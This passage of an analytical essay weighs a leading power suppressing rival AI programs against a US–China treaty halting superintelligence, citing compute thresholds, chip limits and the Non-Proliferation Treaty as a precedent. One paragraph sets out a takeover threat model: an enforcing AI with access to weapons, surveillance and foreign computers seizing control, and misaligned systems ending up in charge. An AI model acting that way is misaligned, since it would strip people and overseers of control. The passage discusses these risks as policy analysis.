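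So a leading autocracy could probably sustain suppression longer than a leading democracy, provided that its AI stayed loyal. But a democracy might not remain democratic. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but serious outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy in a few hands and breaks democratic institutions. The systems used to police other countries would make that breakdown easier, since a president who controlled them could also use them at home. Voters could then no longer end the policy through elections.

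Either kind of government might eventually give up suppression because it would lose trade with every country it held back. If AI made the leader very rich, it could more easily afford this loss. Its allies might be less willing to continue. Forethought points out that if 51 of 100 equal partners shut out the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Japan or the Netherlands might decide that letting China stay competitive in AI was safer than depending on American goodwill forever. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a single country wouldn't have this problem.

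The most serious internal danger is that the leader loses control of the AI that enforces suppression. That AI would need access to weapons, surveillance systems and probably rival countries' computers, which would put it in an unusually good position to take over. *AGI and Lock-in* says that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. It predicts that the problem can be solved with enough time and effort, but says that otherwise AI systems with other goals will probably end up in charge. Those systems might well keep rival AI programs suppressed, but they wouldn't be doing so for the leader's benefit.

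This is more likely if the leader is in a hurry. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of two years, not two months, partly so that it could stop for six months at a critical moment to make its AI safe. The United States couldn't also use those six months to disarm China before China catches up.

Afterward the leading power would have to choose between two other risks. If it kept improving its AI, each new version might behave differently from the last. If it stayed with a version it trusted, a hidden rival program would have a fixed level of capability to surpass.

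### Restraint by agreement

China and the United States could instead agree that neither will build superintelligence for now. The most detailed draft of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with current methods could well cause human extinction. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the two countries. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The ban is strict enough to rule out the training of DeepSeek's R1, which used about four times the 10²⁴ limit.

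The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored data centers. At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because otherwise a small cluster could do more every year until ordinary computers became dangerous. Scher and colleagues call this restriction regrettable but necessary, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

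This treaty would restrain the leader as well as the rival. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead. In return it would get inspectors inside Chinese data centers, which it couldn't get by force without disarming China first. China would also have less reason to cheat, since a treaty that kept both countries from superintelligence would protect it from American dominance. A violation wouldn't have to end the treaty, because if inspectors found a few hundred undeclared chips, China could hand them over. A country under suppression would instead have strong reason to hide its remaining chips more carefully.

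If a state refused to join, the coalition would first deny it AI chips and the equipment to make them, then impose sanctions. If the state still worked toward superintelligence, the coalition could "disrupt, slow, or impede" its projects. The treaty is therefore partly a plan for suppression, but against much weaker opponents. These states couldn't buy chips from China when America wouldn't sell them, because China would be enforcing the ban too. Russia would be the hardest case. It has little AI hardware, but its nuclear weapons would make attacking its data centers about as risky as attacking China's.

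The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, works in a similar way. Nearly every country has joined, some of them to get the help it promises with civilian nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs, and North Korea withdrew and did the same. Four new nuclear powers in over fifty years is far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s, but even one such failure would be too many for a ban on superintelligence if the ban's proponents are right about the danger.

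Aschenbrenner calls hopes for an AI safety treaty "fanciful". He thinks any two governments worried enough to sign one would also believe that a few months' lead could be decisive, so each would be tempted to break out of it and would fear that the other was about to. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might need little time to break out if AI chips still existed. They chose to keep existing chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they rely on inspections and a quick response to deter cheating.

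Pimpale doubts that a leader would sign a treaty from which only the weaker side gains. This objection is strong if the leader expects to win safely, but much weaker if the leader thinks it might lose control of its own AI, because then it also has something to gain from stopping. Scher and colleagues say neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such an agreement.
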